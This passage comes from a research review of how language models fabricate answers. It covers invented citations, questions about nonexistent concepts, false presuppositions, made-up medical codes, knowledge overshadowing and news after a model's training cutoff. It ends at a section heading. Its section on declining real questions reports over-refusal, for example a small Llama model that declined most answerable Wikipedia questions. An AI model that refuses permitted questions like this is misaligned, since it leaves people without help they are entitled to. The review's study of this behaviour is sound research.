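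The models therefore almost never abstained on either common or rare subjects, so abstention could account for little of the lost accuracy. This is reasonable evidence of how the models behave when asked for ten references, which is a request people do make. It is much weaker evidence of how often the same models would invent a paper if the prompt asked for "up to ten" or told them that a short list was fine.

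The required format can also discourage abstention. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to return five papers as structured data with no explanation, and acknowledged that this effectively disabled "I don't know" as an answer. The prompt let the model leave individual fields blank, but omitting a page number is different from stating that it has no fifth paper to list.

If models begin with the papers they know best, longer lists should contain more errors. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found this pattern when they asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on computer science topics. Accuracy was highest for the first two entries and then dropped sharply. For one Mistral model, the share of correct titles fell from 53% in lists of five to 34% in lists of 15. On an obscure subject, a model should run out of papers it knows sooner, so asking for a fixed number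 of references would lead to more errors, although Chen and colleagues did not test that.

Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect when they asked for 10, 20 or 30 references. The two results may be compatible. If the reliable entries are mostly the first two, most of a ten-item list is already unreliable. They also tested several much larger models, which may be able to name ten real papers on most subjects in computer science.

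Some models return shorter lists when the prompt gives them a reason to. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) told ten models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano each produced at most about half as many references as any of the other eight models. They also produced fewer references that Naser could not match to a real paper, even loosely (331 and 587, compared with 958 to 1,616 for each of the others).

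Naser's raw counts are more informative here than the percentages, because the overall rates appear to include answers to prompts that supplied real papers to choose from. Including those easy answers makes a model that offered few references from memory look better. In the comparison condition, the prompt told the models not to cite papers, and none did. Naser concludes from this that requests for citations cause the fabrication, but the result doesn't show what the models would have done with no instruction about citations.

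Naser suggests that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano may have been trained to list a paper only when they were fairly sure of it. If so, their lists should be shortest on the topics with the least literature. Naser compared the models' total output but not the length of their lists on common and rare topics, so the reported data can't confirm this explanation.

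## Questions about things that do not exist

A researcher who asks a model about an obscure paper or subject has to check every answer, because the model may have learned something about it. If the paper or subject doesn't exist, any specific answer is a fabrication, so the researcher doesn't need to check whether it is correct. The fabrication rate is then 100% minus the abstention rate, counting "there is no such thing" as an abstention.

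In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) put questions like this to more than 20 models. They made 62,411 concepts from parts of real ones. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and 25,510 are names, mostly of events.

### An invented train crash

A program made each nonexistent term by replacing half the words in a real one. The new words came from other real terms or were blends of two words. For example, the program blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". It made each nonexistent name by joining a phrase that recurs in names of that kind to a rarer fragment. For example, it joined "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human", both taken from conference names, to make "Methods in Intelligent Human".

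The same procedure produced the "Delta Air train crash" when applied to accidents, presumably by joining part of an airline's name to "train crash". The program then searched for each candidate, in four capitalization patterns, in Dolma, an open corpus of more than two trillion tokens. It found 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates (28%) and discarded them. The Delta Air train crash had no matches, so it stayed. Jung and Gonen also thinned out names that shared a pattern, leaving a final 62,411.

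They then asked models where the crash took place. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Mistral 7B answered that the crash was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Qwen 3 8B answered that no such crash seemed to be well documented, but added that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

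Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer abstained. On a sample of 120 answers, its judgments matched those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators' judgments matched each other. But when Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions, they found invented or incorrect claims about related subjects in 11, so the rates below miss some fabrication.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on impossible coding requests and found that models sometimes warned that something was wrong but went ahead anyway. The three models that hallucinated least included a warning in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models.

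### What the question takes for granted

Six open models answered questions about all 62,411 concepts. The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the concept as real, averaged over 17 categories.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
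| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| All six | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

Gemma 3 fabricated ten times as often as Llama 3.1 and more than four times as often as its predecessor. None of the models had any evidence, so differences this large must come from how developers built and trained them.

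The models also fabricated twice as often when asked what a concept meant as when asked whether it existed. Linguists have a standard explanation for why people are misled by questions like the first. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, illustrate it with the question "How old is the king of France?", which presupposes that France has a king. A listener who knows it doesn't should object, but one who isn't sure may accept the premise, which linguists call accommodation.

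People accept plausible premises more readily than implausible ones. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, point out that a stranger who mentions taking a dog to the vet is easier to believe than one who mentions taking a penguin. Jung and Gonen found a weak but similar tendency in models, which fabricated more often when a nonexistent concept more closely resembled the real one it was based on (rank correlation 0.21).

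A chat model may accept a question's premise for a simpler reason than a person does. In ordinary writing, a question about what something means is usually about a real thing and is usually followed by an explanation, so the most likely continuation is an explanation.

But presupposition can't explain the whole table. Questions about when and where also take the concept's existence for granted, yet Llama 3.1 fabricated less on those than when asked outright whether the thing existed. Questions about meaning are also easier to answer by guessing from the words themselves. Levamisole is a deworming drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so it's easy to guess roughly what "levamisole dermatitis" would be. All six models fabricated meanings less often in the category with names like "Airsicol" and "Clutterine", which offer fewer clues, than in the category that includes "levamisole dermatitis".

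Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, keeping each claim fixed and changing only how strongly the user presupposed it. They used about 13,000 claims, most of them simply true or false, and worded the question about each in five ways, from a neutral enquiry to a demand for an article with supporting evidence. Models agreed with false claims more often as the presupposition grew stronger. With the strongest wording, even models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 37–70% of the false claims.

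These claims concerned real subjects, so a presupposition can sway a model even when the model has evidence. It can also lead the model to fabricate new material. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two open models had supported a false claim, and found made-up evidence in about 12% of them. Nearly all of the answers with made-up evidence were responses to the two strongest versions of the prompt, which asked for a piece of writing. The request for an article may have mattered as much as the presupposition, just as a request for exactly ten references can lead a model to invent some.

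Models also differ greatly in how often they reject a false premise. Sieker and colleagues asked three of them, in German, about politicians who had supposedly appeared at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected the premise 84% of the time and Mistral 7B 2.4%.

### Absent from the corpus, but perhaps real

An exact search of one corpus can't prove that something doesn't exist. Dolma's text ends in 2023, and a concept may appear in the corpus under slightly different wording. Jung and Gonen used a subset of 2,260 concepts to check how much this matters.

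The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for the concepts with Google Search, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. They then had it suggest other wordings with the same meaning, and 156 concepts (6.9%) appeared in Dolma under at least one of these. The second figure is probably an overestimate, because some of the rewordings changed the meaning. Removing either group changed no model's rate by more than 1.7 percentage points for any wording.

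A model might also treat an unfamiliar term as a mistake for a real one and answer about the real one without saying so. Jung and Gonen looked for fabricated answers that used a nearly identical term found in Dolma. Even if all of these were reasonable corrections, counting them as abstentions would lower the average fabrication rate by only 0.45 points.

They could not reliably count answers that switched to a completely different subject. *Refusing the Impossible* suggests that such switches are fairly common in code. When requests involved plausible but non-existent entities, 18% of the hallucinations were ordinary, real code with the fictional name attached. The model still misleads the user by presenting the fictional thing as real, but it has not made up the whole answer.

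The checks do not solve the problem of "levamisole dermatitis", because a phrase can be missing from every corpus and still have an obvious meaning. If a model explains such a phrase without mentioning that nobody uses it, the answer is at worst a mild fabrication, while a date and place for an imaginary train crash are plainly invented. The rates for names are therefore more convincing than the rates for terms.

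### Larger, reasoning and specialist models

Jung and Gonen found that larger models were not always better at recognising that a concept was unfamiliar. Averaged over the four basic questions and both kinds of concept, fabrication in the Qwen 3 family fell from 21% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7% at 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it rose from 8% at 8 billion parameters to 22% at 70 billion.

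A model's size alone evidently doesn't determine how often it treats invented things as real. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models about invented animals, plants, bacteria, medicines, businesses, events and products. Llama 3.1 treated them as real 13% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 24% with 70 billion and 7% with 405 billion. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did so 41% of the time.

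The results for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are harder to interpret. With its reasoning set to low, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B treated invented terms as real 4% of the time when asked whether they existed and 55% of the time when asked what they meant. At the medium setting, the rate for questions about meaning fell to 41%. But the model often ran out of space before reaching an answer at that setting, and Jung and Gonen left out the unfinished answers. It finished only a quarter of the questions about where a term came from. The improvement could therefore come from which questions it finished.

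Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models fabricate more than others, but they didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning. Sathyanathan and colleagues made that comparison and found that reasoning raised overall accuracy by roughly 2 to 11 percentage points. The reasoning versions still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. They also gave fewer neutral answers, so their mistakes sounded more certain.

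BullshitBench, a test published by the model-ranking company Arena, found the opposite. Its 100 questions combine real terminology in ways that make no sense. For several families of models, reasoning made clear objections less common. Differences between developers were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro to 48%, and GPT-4o-mini to 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges, which may have helped it a little, and newer models have since taken the lead. These questions also differ from sensible questions about invented things, because a model can spot the incoherence by working through the question.

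Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, fabricated answers to 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the original. But BioMistral fabricated more often than the general model it came from (76% against 67%), and so did SaulLM, a legal model (90% against 64%).

### Declining on real subjects too

Low fabrication on invented concepts is impressive only if the model still answers questions about real ones, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never fabricate but would be useless. Jung and Gonen found that the three core models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones.

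Bang and colleagues measured the downside more directly. They asked the models about the invented names and also gave them 5,000 short questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. The figures for five of the models are below.

| Model | Treated invented things as real | Declined Wikipedia questions | Answered Wikipedia questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 9% |
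| Qwen 2.5 14B | 30% | 16% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% | 17% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks reliable in the first column largely because it declined almost everything. But models differ in how much helpfulness they lose by being cautious about invented things. Llama 3.1 405B was better than the 8B version on all three measures, and Qwen 2.5 14B accepted far fewer invented names than Mistral 7B while declining only slightly more real questions.

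Bang and colleagues count every refusal of a Wikipedia question as a false refusal, on the grounds that the answer was in the training data. This is rather harsh, because a small model may have retained nothing from a page it saw once, and then it is right to decline. The models tested are all old now, and their rates are little evidence about current ones, but any test of invented concepts should still also report how often models refuse questions about real ones.

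### Whether invented concepts can stand in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen propose testing models with invented concepts instead of rare real ones, which are hard to use because someone has to find the right answers. To support this, they asked eight models the same kinds of questions about rare concepts, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. They calculated how often the model abstained for each of the 64 combinations of model, question wording and kind of concept (term or name).

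Across those settings, abstention on invented concepts correlated more strongly with abstention on rare concepts (0.755) than with abstention on common ones (0.322). When models declined to answer about invented or rare concepts, they gave a similar mix of responses, such as expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typing error. For common concepts, they more often accepted that the thing was real but declined to give it a date or place. In all eight models, the mix for rare concepts was closer to the mix for invented concepts than to the mix for common ones.

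This is good evidence that models which readily decline questions about invented things also tend to decline questions about rare things, but it doesn't show that they decline both equally often. If every model's abstention rate were exactly 40 percentage points lower on rare concepts than on invented ones, the correlation would still be 1. Jung and Gonen don't tabulate abstention rates for rare or common concepts, so the size of the gap is unknown. The 64 settings also come from only eight models, and differences in how often those models decline questions in general could produce much of the correlation.

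The results also do not establish the fabrication claim for rare concepts. A model's answer about a rare concept may be correct, unlike an answer about an invented concept, which must be fabricated. Jung and Gonen recorded whether the models abstained on real concepts, not whether their answers were correct.

In the tests by Bang and colleagues, GPT-4o declined to go along with 58% of the invented names, but it declined only 4% of the Wikipedia questions and answered 43% of them wrongly. Most models declined more often when the questions came from obscure pages, but GPT-4o rarely declined however obscure the page was. The two tests asked different kinds of question, and even the subject of an obscure Wikipedia page is better documented than many rare concepts. Still, anyone who judged GPT-4o by the invented names would have expected it to decline far more of the real questions.

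## Where frequency fails to predict fabrication

In most of the experiments so far, models did worse on subjects with less text about them. Zhong and colleagues found this for paper authors, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), the 38-model experiment on reference lists, found it for most models. But an experiment with medical codes found almost no relationship between how common something is and how often models invent an answer about it.

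In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hospital discharge summaries and asked for the SNOMED CT code of each medical phrase. SNOMED CT is a catalogue of more than 350,000 medical concepts, each with a numerical code, such as 233604007 for pneumonia. The codes let software recognise a condition however a doctor words it.

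### Codes that don't exist

The correlations come from a version of the task in which Born and colleagues marked the phrases for the models. The prompt required a numerical code for every phrase, so the models could not decline. The researchers counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the current US release of SNOMED CT.

To estimate how common each concept is, the researchers ran a commercial medical-concept tagger on 100,000 discharge summaries and counted the tags. The correlation between a concept's count and the share of nonexistent codes that models gave for it was −0.039, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but accounts for only about 0.15% of the variation. For the frequency of the phrase itself, the correlation was −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero, and models were about as likely to invent a code for a standard phrase as for a one-off misspelling.

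However, nonexistent codes were a minority of the false answers, as the figures for the three models show.

| Model | Correct code | Real code for something else | Nonexistent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |

A real code for the wrong concept is also a fabrication, and a more dangerous one, because software can't catch it by checking that the code exists. Born and colleagues do not report whether these errors become more common as concepts get rarer, so their result covers only one kind of fabrication and is not evidence for or against the accuracy claim. Many of the models' answers were close in meaning to the answer key but didn't match it. The key came largely from software made by the researchers' own company, so a reasonable answer could differ from it. In one summary, for example, the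 original annotation had the code for measuring creatinine, and the revised key has the code for measuring it in serum.

### Common concepts with rare codes

One possible explanation is that discharge summaries are a poor guide to what is in models' training data. The summaries are confidential, so the training data probably contains few of them, and hospital staff write about different things from people on the web. These differences would weaken any correlation, but they seem unlikely to hide a strong one, because textbooks and health websites also write a lot about the conditions that are common in hospitals.

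More plausibly, the researchers counted the wrong thing. A doctor writes "pneumonia", not "233604007", so a concept can appear thousands of times in a model's training data without its code. And because the digits are unrelated to the meaning, the model can't infer them.

In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) tested this idea with GPT-4 on other catalogues. They counted how often each term and each code appeared in PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical papers, and correlated each count with whether GPT-4 gave the right code.

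| What GPT-4 had to supply | Correlation of accuracy with mentions of the term | Correlation of accuracy with mentions of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Codes for symptoms and abnormalities | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Codes for parts of the cell | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Codes for proteins | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Gene symbols for proteins | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The terms for symptoms and abnormalities appeared about 22,000 times each on average, while their codes appeared about once each. GPT-4 got 8% of these codes right. If Do and colleagues had counted only the terms, they would have found almost no effect of frequency, much as Born and colleagues did.

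Unlike arbitrary codes, many gene symbols abbreviate the gene's name, as TP53 does for "tumor protein p53". They are also very common in papers. GPT-4 got 95% of them right. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, trained a small Llama model on 200 pairs of names and identifiers from each of three catalogues. Training on gene symbols improved its answers for pairs outside the training set, but training on arbitrary codes hardly did.

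Newer models had the same trouble with arbitrary codes. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on about 23,000 terms. The models gave the right code for fewer than 1% of the many terms that curators had never used to describe a disease or a protein.

The SNOMED CT results hint at the same problem. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were mainly abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. These abbreviations are common in hospital notes but probably seldom appear next to a SNOMED CT code. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered "787-2", a correct code for MCV in LOINC, a different catalogue used for laboratory tests, so it had apparently learned a code for MCV but not the SNOMED CT one.

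### How the counts were used

A correlation can also be small because the things being compared don't differ much. Born and colleagues don't report the range of their counts, but it is probably wide, since some concepts appear once in their 272 annotated summaries and one appears 786 times. However, the test covered only 3,845 concepts, about 1% of the catalogue, and it missed most of the truly rare ones because each concept had to appear in one of 68 summaries.

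The median concept appears only twice in the annotated summaries, so many of the invention rates are based on one or two phrases. Random variation in those rates would make a real relationship look weaker.

The researchers also appear to have correlated raw counts instead of their logarithms or ranks, which matters when a few concepts are far more common than the rest. In a hypothetical catalogue of 1,000 concepts, 600 might appear 10 times, 300 appear 100 times, 80 appear 1,000 times, 18 appear 10,000 times and two appear 100,000 times. If the share of invented codes fell by exactly three percentage points with each tenfold rise in frequency, from 20% to 8%, its correlation with the logarithm of the count would be −1, but its correlation with the raw count would be only −0.37. A similar distortion could have shrunk a correlation of about −0.1 to −0.039, though −0.1 would still be weak.

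Born and colleagues could check the range and the effect of logarithms with counts they already have. To find out whether discharge summaries are a poor proxy or the codes are too rare, they would need counts from text like the models' training data. Given the experiments on other catalogues, rarity is the most convincing explanation, but nobody has yet done the equivalent count for SNOMED CT.

### Two people called Abe Lincoln

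Shared names can make a model look worse on obscure subjects than it is. In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) examined three popular tests, including PopQA, and found that 8–30% of the long-tail questions were about something that shared its name with something else.

*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) gives the example of Abe Lincoln, a name shared by a president and a musician. If a program generates the question "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" from the musician's database entry, the answer key contains only the musician's birthplace. A model that answers "Kentucky" is then marked wrong, even though that answer is right for the president.

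This can make accuracy appear to drop when it doesn't. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of questions about famous people and 60% of questions about obscure people, but 30% of the questions about obscure people use a name shared with someone famous. If the model always answers those questions about the famous person, its measured accuracy on obscure people falls to 42%. If it also never abstains, its measured fabrication rate rises from 40% to 58%, although many of the extra answers counted as fabrications are true of the famous person.

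Real answer keys sometimes omit valid answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, cite the question "Who is the creator of Finale?", which could refer to an album or a song. The key accepts only the musician Madeon. They reviewed 50 cases in which their search system failed to find a passage with the expected answer and attributed 24% of them to ambiguity. *A²Search* (2025) estimates that 14.7% of PopQA questions have valid alternative answers.

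When Xion and colleagues specified which person or thing each question was about, accuracy rose by up to 24.7%. The gains were much larger for systems that search documents than for models answering from memory, probably because a search for an ambiguous name can return pages about the wrong person, while a clearer question helps a model answering from memory only if it has learned something about the right one.

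Ambiguity therefore explains only part of the apparent effect of obscurity in these tests. It can't explain the drop that Kandpal and colleagues found when they deleted documents and retrained their model, because they asked the same questions before and after.

### When a common fact displaces a rare one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* for errors in which a model neglects one condition in a question and gives an answer that fits the others. For example, a model may answer about a president when the question specifies a musician with the same name.

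In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", a paper whose lead author was Yi Tay. The model named Kaplan, the lead author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws. This risk can't be predicted from the number of citations to Tay's paper alone, because it also depends on how famous Kaplan's paper is.

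Their proposed law describes how often a popular answer displaces a rare one. R is the share of questions about the rare fact that receive the popular answer, divided by the share of questions about the popular fact that receive it. If a model gives the popular answer to 45% of the rare questions and 90% of the popular ones, R is 0.5. The law has three parts, each describing what happens when one quantity changes and the other two stay fixed:

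R = α log(P/P₀)

R = β log(L/L₀)

R = γ log(S/S₀)

P is the number of training examples of the popular fact divided by the number for the rare one. L is the length of the question divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare fact. For example, a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". The distinguishing word is "singer", one of seven, so L is 7. S is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results.

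According to the law, each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. Only the ratio of the rival's examples to the fact's examples matters, so a fact with 100 examples and a rival with 10,000 should be as vulnerable as a fact with one example and a rival with 100. If so, even a fairly common fact can be at risk when its rival is much more common.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens, which let them control exactly how often each "fact" appeared. In each set of examples, a rare fact appeared once and a competing fact appeared between two and 100 times. The error rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the competing fact's count. Since the rare fact always appeared once, this is good evidence that competition matters. But the experiment doesn't establish that only the ratio between the two counts matters. Testing that would require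 comparing, for example, one example against 100 with ten against 1,000.

They also trained existing models on invented facts in ordinary English. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer "Dubai" for all six. Curves fitted to the random-token experiments predicted the error rates in these tests with an average relative error of 8%.

The displaced fact is often still in the model. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that compares the model's predictions for the full question with its predictions when a key word is hidden. For each possible next token y, it calculates:

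score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with the word hidden)

Qwen answered a question about a famous African researcher in machine learning with "Yoshua Bengio", who is Canadian. That answer would still be likely if "African" were hidden, so subtracting the score each answer gets with the word hidden lowers Bengio's score and favours names that depend on the word. On the random-token test, this subtraction raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 22% to 50% without further training, so the model must have already stored many of the answers it had been getting wrong.

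The law's claim about size is harder to reconcile with other results. R rose with model size, but larger models in the reference-list experiment usually did better on both rare and common subjects. Both findings could be true, because a larger model can learn many more rare facts and still be more likely to confuse a rare fact with a popular one when the two are worded alike. The models Zhang and colleagues trained also had at most 13 billion parameters and very little training data.

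Evidence from real training data is weaker because it consists of a few chosen prompts. When Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo, an open model, to name outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in OLMo's training corpus and none of female ones. With no mentions of female AI scientists, P is undefined, and missing evidence alone could explain the error.

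Overshadowing might also explain some of the real but wrong codes in the SNOMED CT experiment, if the code of a common concept displaced that of a rarer, related one. Born and colleagues found that the wrong codes were about as likely to be too specific as too general, which counts against the simplest version of this idea, in which general concepts displace specific ones.

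## Recent events, with and without web search

A famous event can still be rare in a model's training data if it happened shortly before the developers collected the text. If it happened after the knowledge cutoff, a model without web search has no information about it. Some models decline to answer almost every question about such events, while others keep answering. Web search solves much of this problem, but a chatbot can fail to search when it needs to or can find the wrong page.

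### Why evidence thins before the cutoff

People write about an event for years, first in news reports and later in analysis, coverage of court cases and anniversaries, a growing Wikipedia article, and passing mentions in articles about other things. Suppose an event produces 100 articles in its first week and then 20 mentions a month for five years, for a total of 1,300. A model whose training data ends a month after the event could have learned from only about 120 of them. These numbers are invented, and the real pace must vary a lot, but any model's training data will include only the earliest part of what people eventually write about the last few months it covers.

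The way developers collect text adds to the imbalance. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. A page from 2018 that stays online can appear in snapshots from 2019, 2021 and 2023, while a page written just before the last snapshot can appear only once. Developers try to remove repeated pages, but copies with small differences often survive.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed how out of date this can make a model. They defined a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is low when a model gives a high probability to the words that come next, so the effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

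RedPajama, an open model, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in that data were versions from before 2023, mostly from web snapshots. Models trained on the Pile, an older collection, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile's creators had included three times. A version of one of these models trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

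This is good evidence that the number of copies affects which version a model learns best. But Cheng and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions about events.

### Nearly five years of news questions

For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) questioned models directly about news events. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them into stories, each covered by ten outlets on average. An AI model drafted about 8,400 questions, and the researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke, such as when an actor died. All the questions came from British and American news sites, so they cover events with plenty of English coverage.

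The prompt instructed models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the reference answer and separately flagged refusals and evasive replies. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

To estimate where each model's knowledge ended, the researchers put its scores in date order and ran a changepoint algorithm, which divides the timeline into stretches within which scores are similar. A penalty for each extra division keeps the algorithm from treating every week of low scores as a cutoff.

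The estimates often differed from the cutoffs that developers or the models themselves gave. OpenAI lists a July 2024 cutoff for its open model gpt-oss-120b, but the algorithm found a sharp drop in September 2023, and the model gave its cutoff as September 2021. A model that is wrong about its own cutoff by years can't reliably use an event's date to decide whether to answer.

Pęzik and colleagues maintain an online leaderboard with monthly scores for some newer models. The table compares three of these models, released between August and November 2025, with months counted back from each developer's declared cutoff month.

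| Months before declared cutoff | GPT-5 (cutoff September 2024) | Gemini 3 Pro (January 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 1.69 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

All three models did much worse on the final month or two than on earlier news, which is expected if evidence thins before the cutoff. But the length of the decline varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro's score held up until two months before its cutoff, while Claude Opus 4.5's had already fallen by more than half six months before its own. Developers may mean different things by a cutoff, since one could give the date of the last document of any kind and another the date when coverage becomes sparse. Each monthly score is also based on only about 30 questions, and some months were harder than others.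 For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.14 on August 2021, well below the months on either side, and most other models dipped there too.

### A partly known period

The algorithm divided Claude Sonnet 4's results into three periods: up to February 2023, from then until December 2024, and afterwards. The model's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 to 0.05 across these periods, and the share of questions it declined rose from 29% to 47% to 95%. So for nearly two years of news it could answer only about half the questions, even though Anthropic's declared cutoff was January 2025.

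Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text. The monthly scores fit the idea of a later, smaller addition. They fell to 0.54 for April 2024 but recovered to 1.21 for November 2024, just before the cutoff. If coverage had simply thinned towards the end, the scores would not have recovered like that.

The date of the first drop is harder to explain with Anthropic's training schedule. At least a dozen models from nine companies had their first changepoint in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that all nine finished a stage of training that month. A shared source of web text might have become less complete, or the questions might have become harder. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro show no lasting drop then.

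### Declining or guessing after the cutoff

All the models had the same instruction to write "I don't know", but they differed greatly in how often they declined questions about events after their last changepoint. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B only 13%.

Declining to answer and inventing an answer both score zero, so the scores alone don't show which a model did. On questions about 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost stopped fabricating but averaged 0, while Gemma 3 4B, which had not, averaged 0.14.

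A cautious model can score lower than one that guesses more readily. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly every question about 2025 and got all 15 of its attempts wrong. PLLuM, a Polish model made by training Mistral's model further, got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues attribute such marks to lucky guesses and grading errors.

Combining the scores with the refusal rates gives a rough fabrication rate. If a partly right answer counts as half right, gpt-oss-120b's average of 0.72 out of 2 on older news means it got 36% of the questions right. It declined to answer 5.9%, which leaves 58.1% wrong. The table applies the same calculation to the three models with published figures for each period.

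| Model and period | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, to February 2023 | 62.5% | 28.7% | 8.8% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, to December 2024 | 46.5% | 46.8% | 6.7% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, afterwards | 2.5% | 95.1% | 2.4% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b, to September 2023 | 36.0% | 5.9% | 58.1% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-120b, afterwards | 9.5% | 32.2% | 58.3% | 86% |
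| Gemma 3 4B, to January 2024 | 18.0% | 0.4% | 81.6% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B, afterwards | 7.0% | 12.6% | 80.4% | 92% |

By this estimate, none of the three models fabricated noticeably more often on recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated less often, because the number of questions it declined rose by more than its number of correct answers fell. For the other two, the rise in declined questions about matched the fall in correct answers, but they were already getting most questions wrong. The answers they did attempt still became less reliable.

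The result for gpt-oss-120b depends on how many of its answers were only partly right. If all its marks had come from partly right answers, its completely wrong answers would have risen from 22% to 49% of questions. Its later period also includes ten months before its declared cutoff, for which it probably had some evidence. Even so, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 3 4B clearly fabricated far more than Claude Sonnet 4 about events they had little or no evidence for, despite an explicit invitation to decline.

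### Denying a real event

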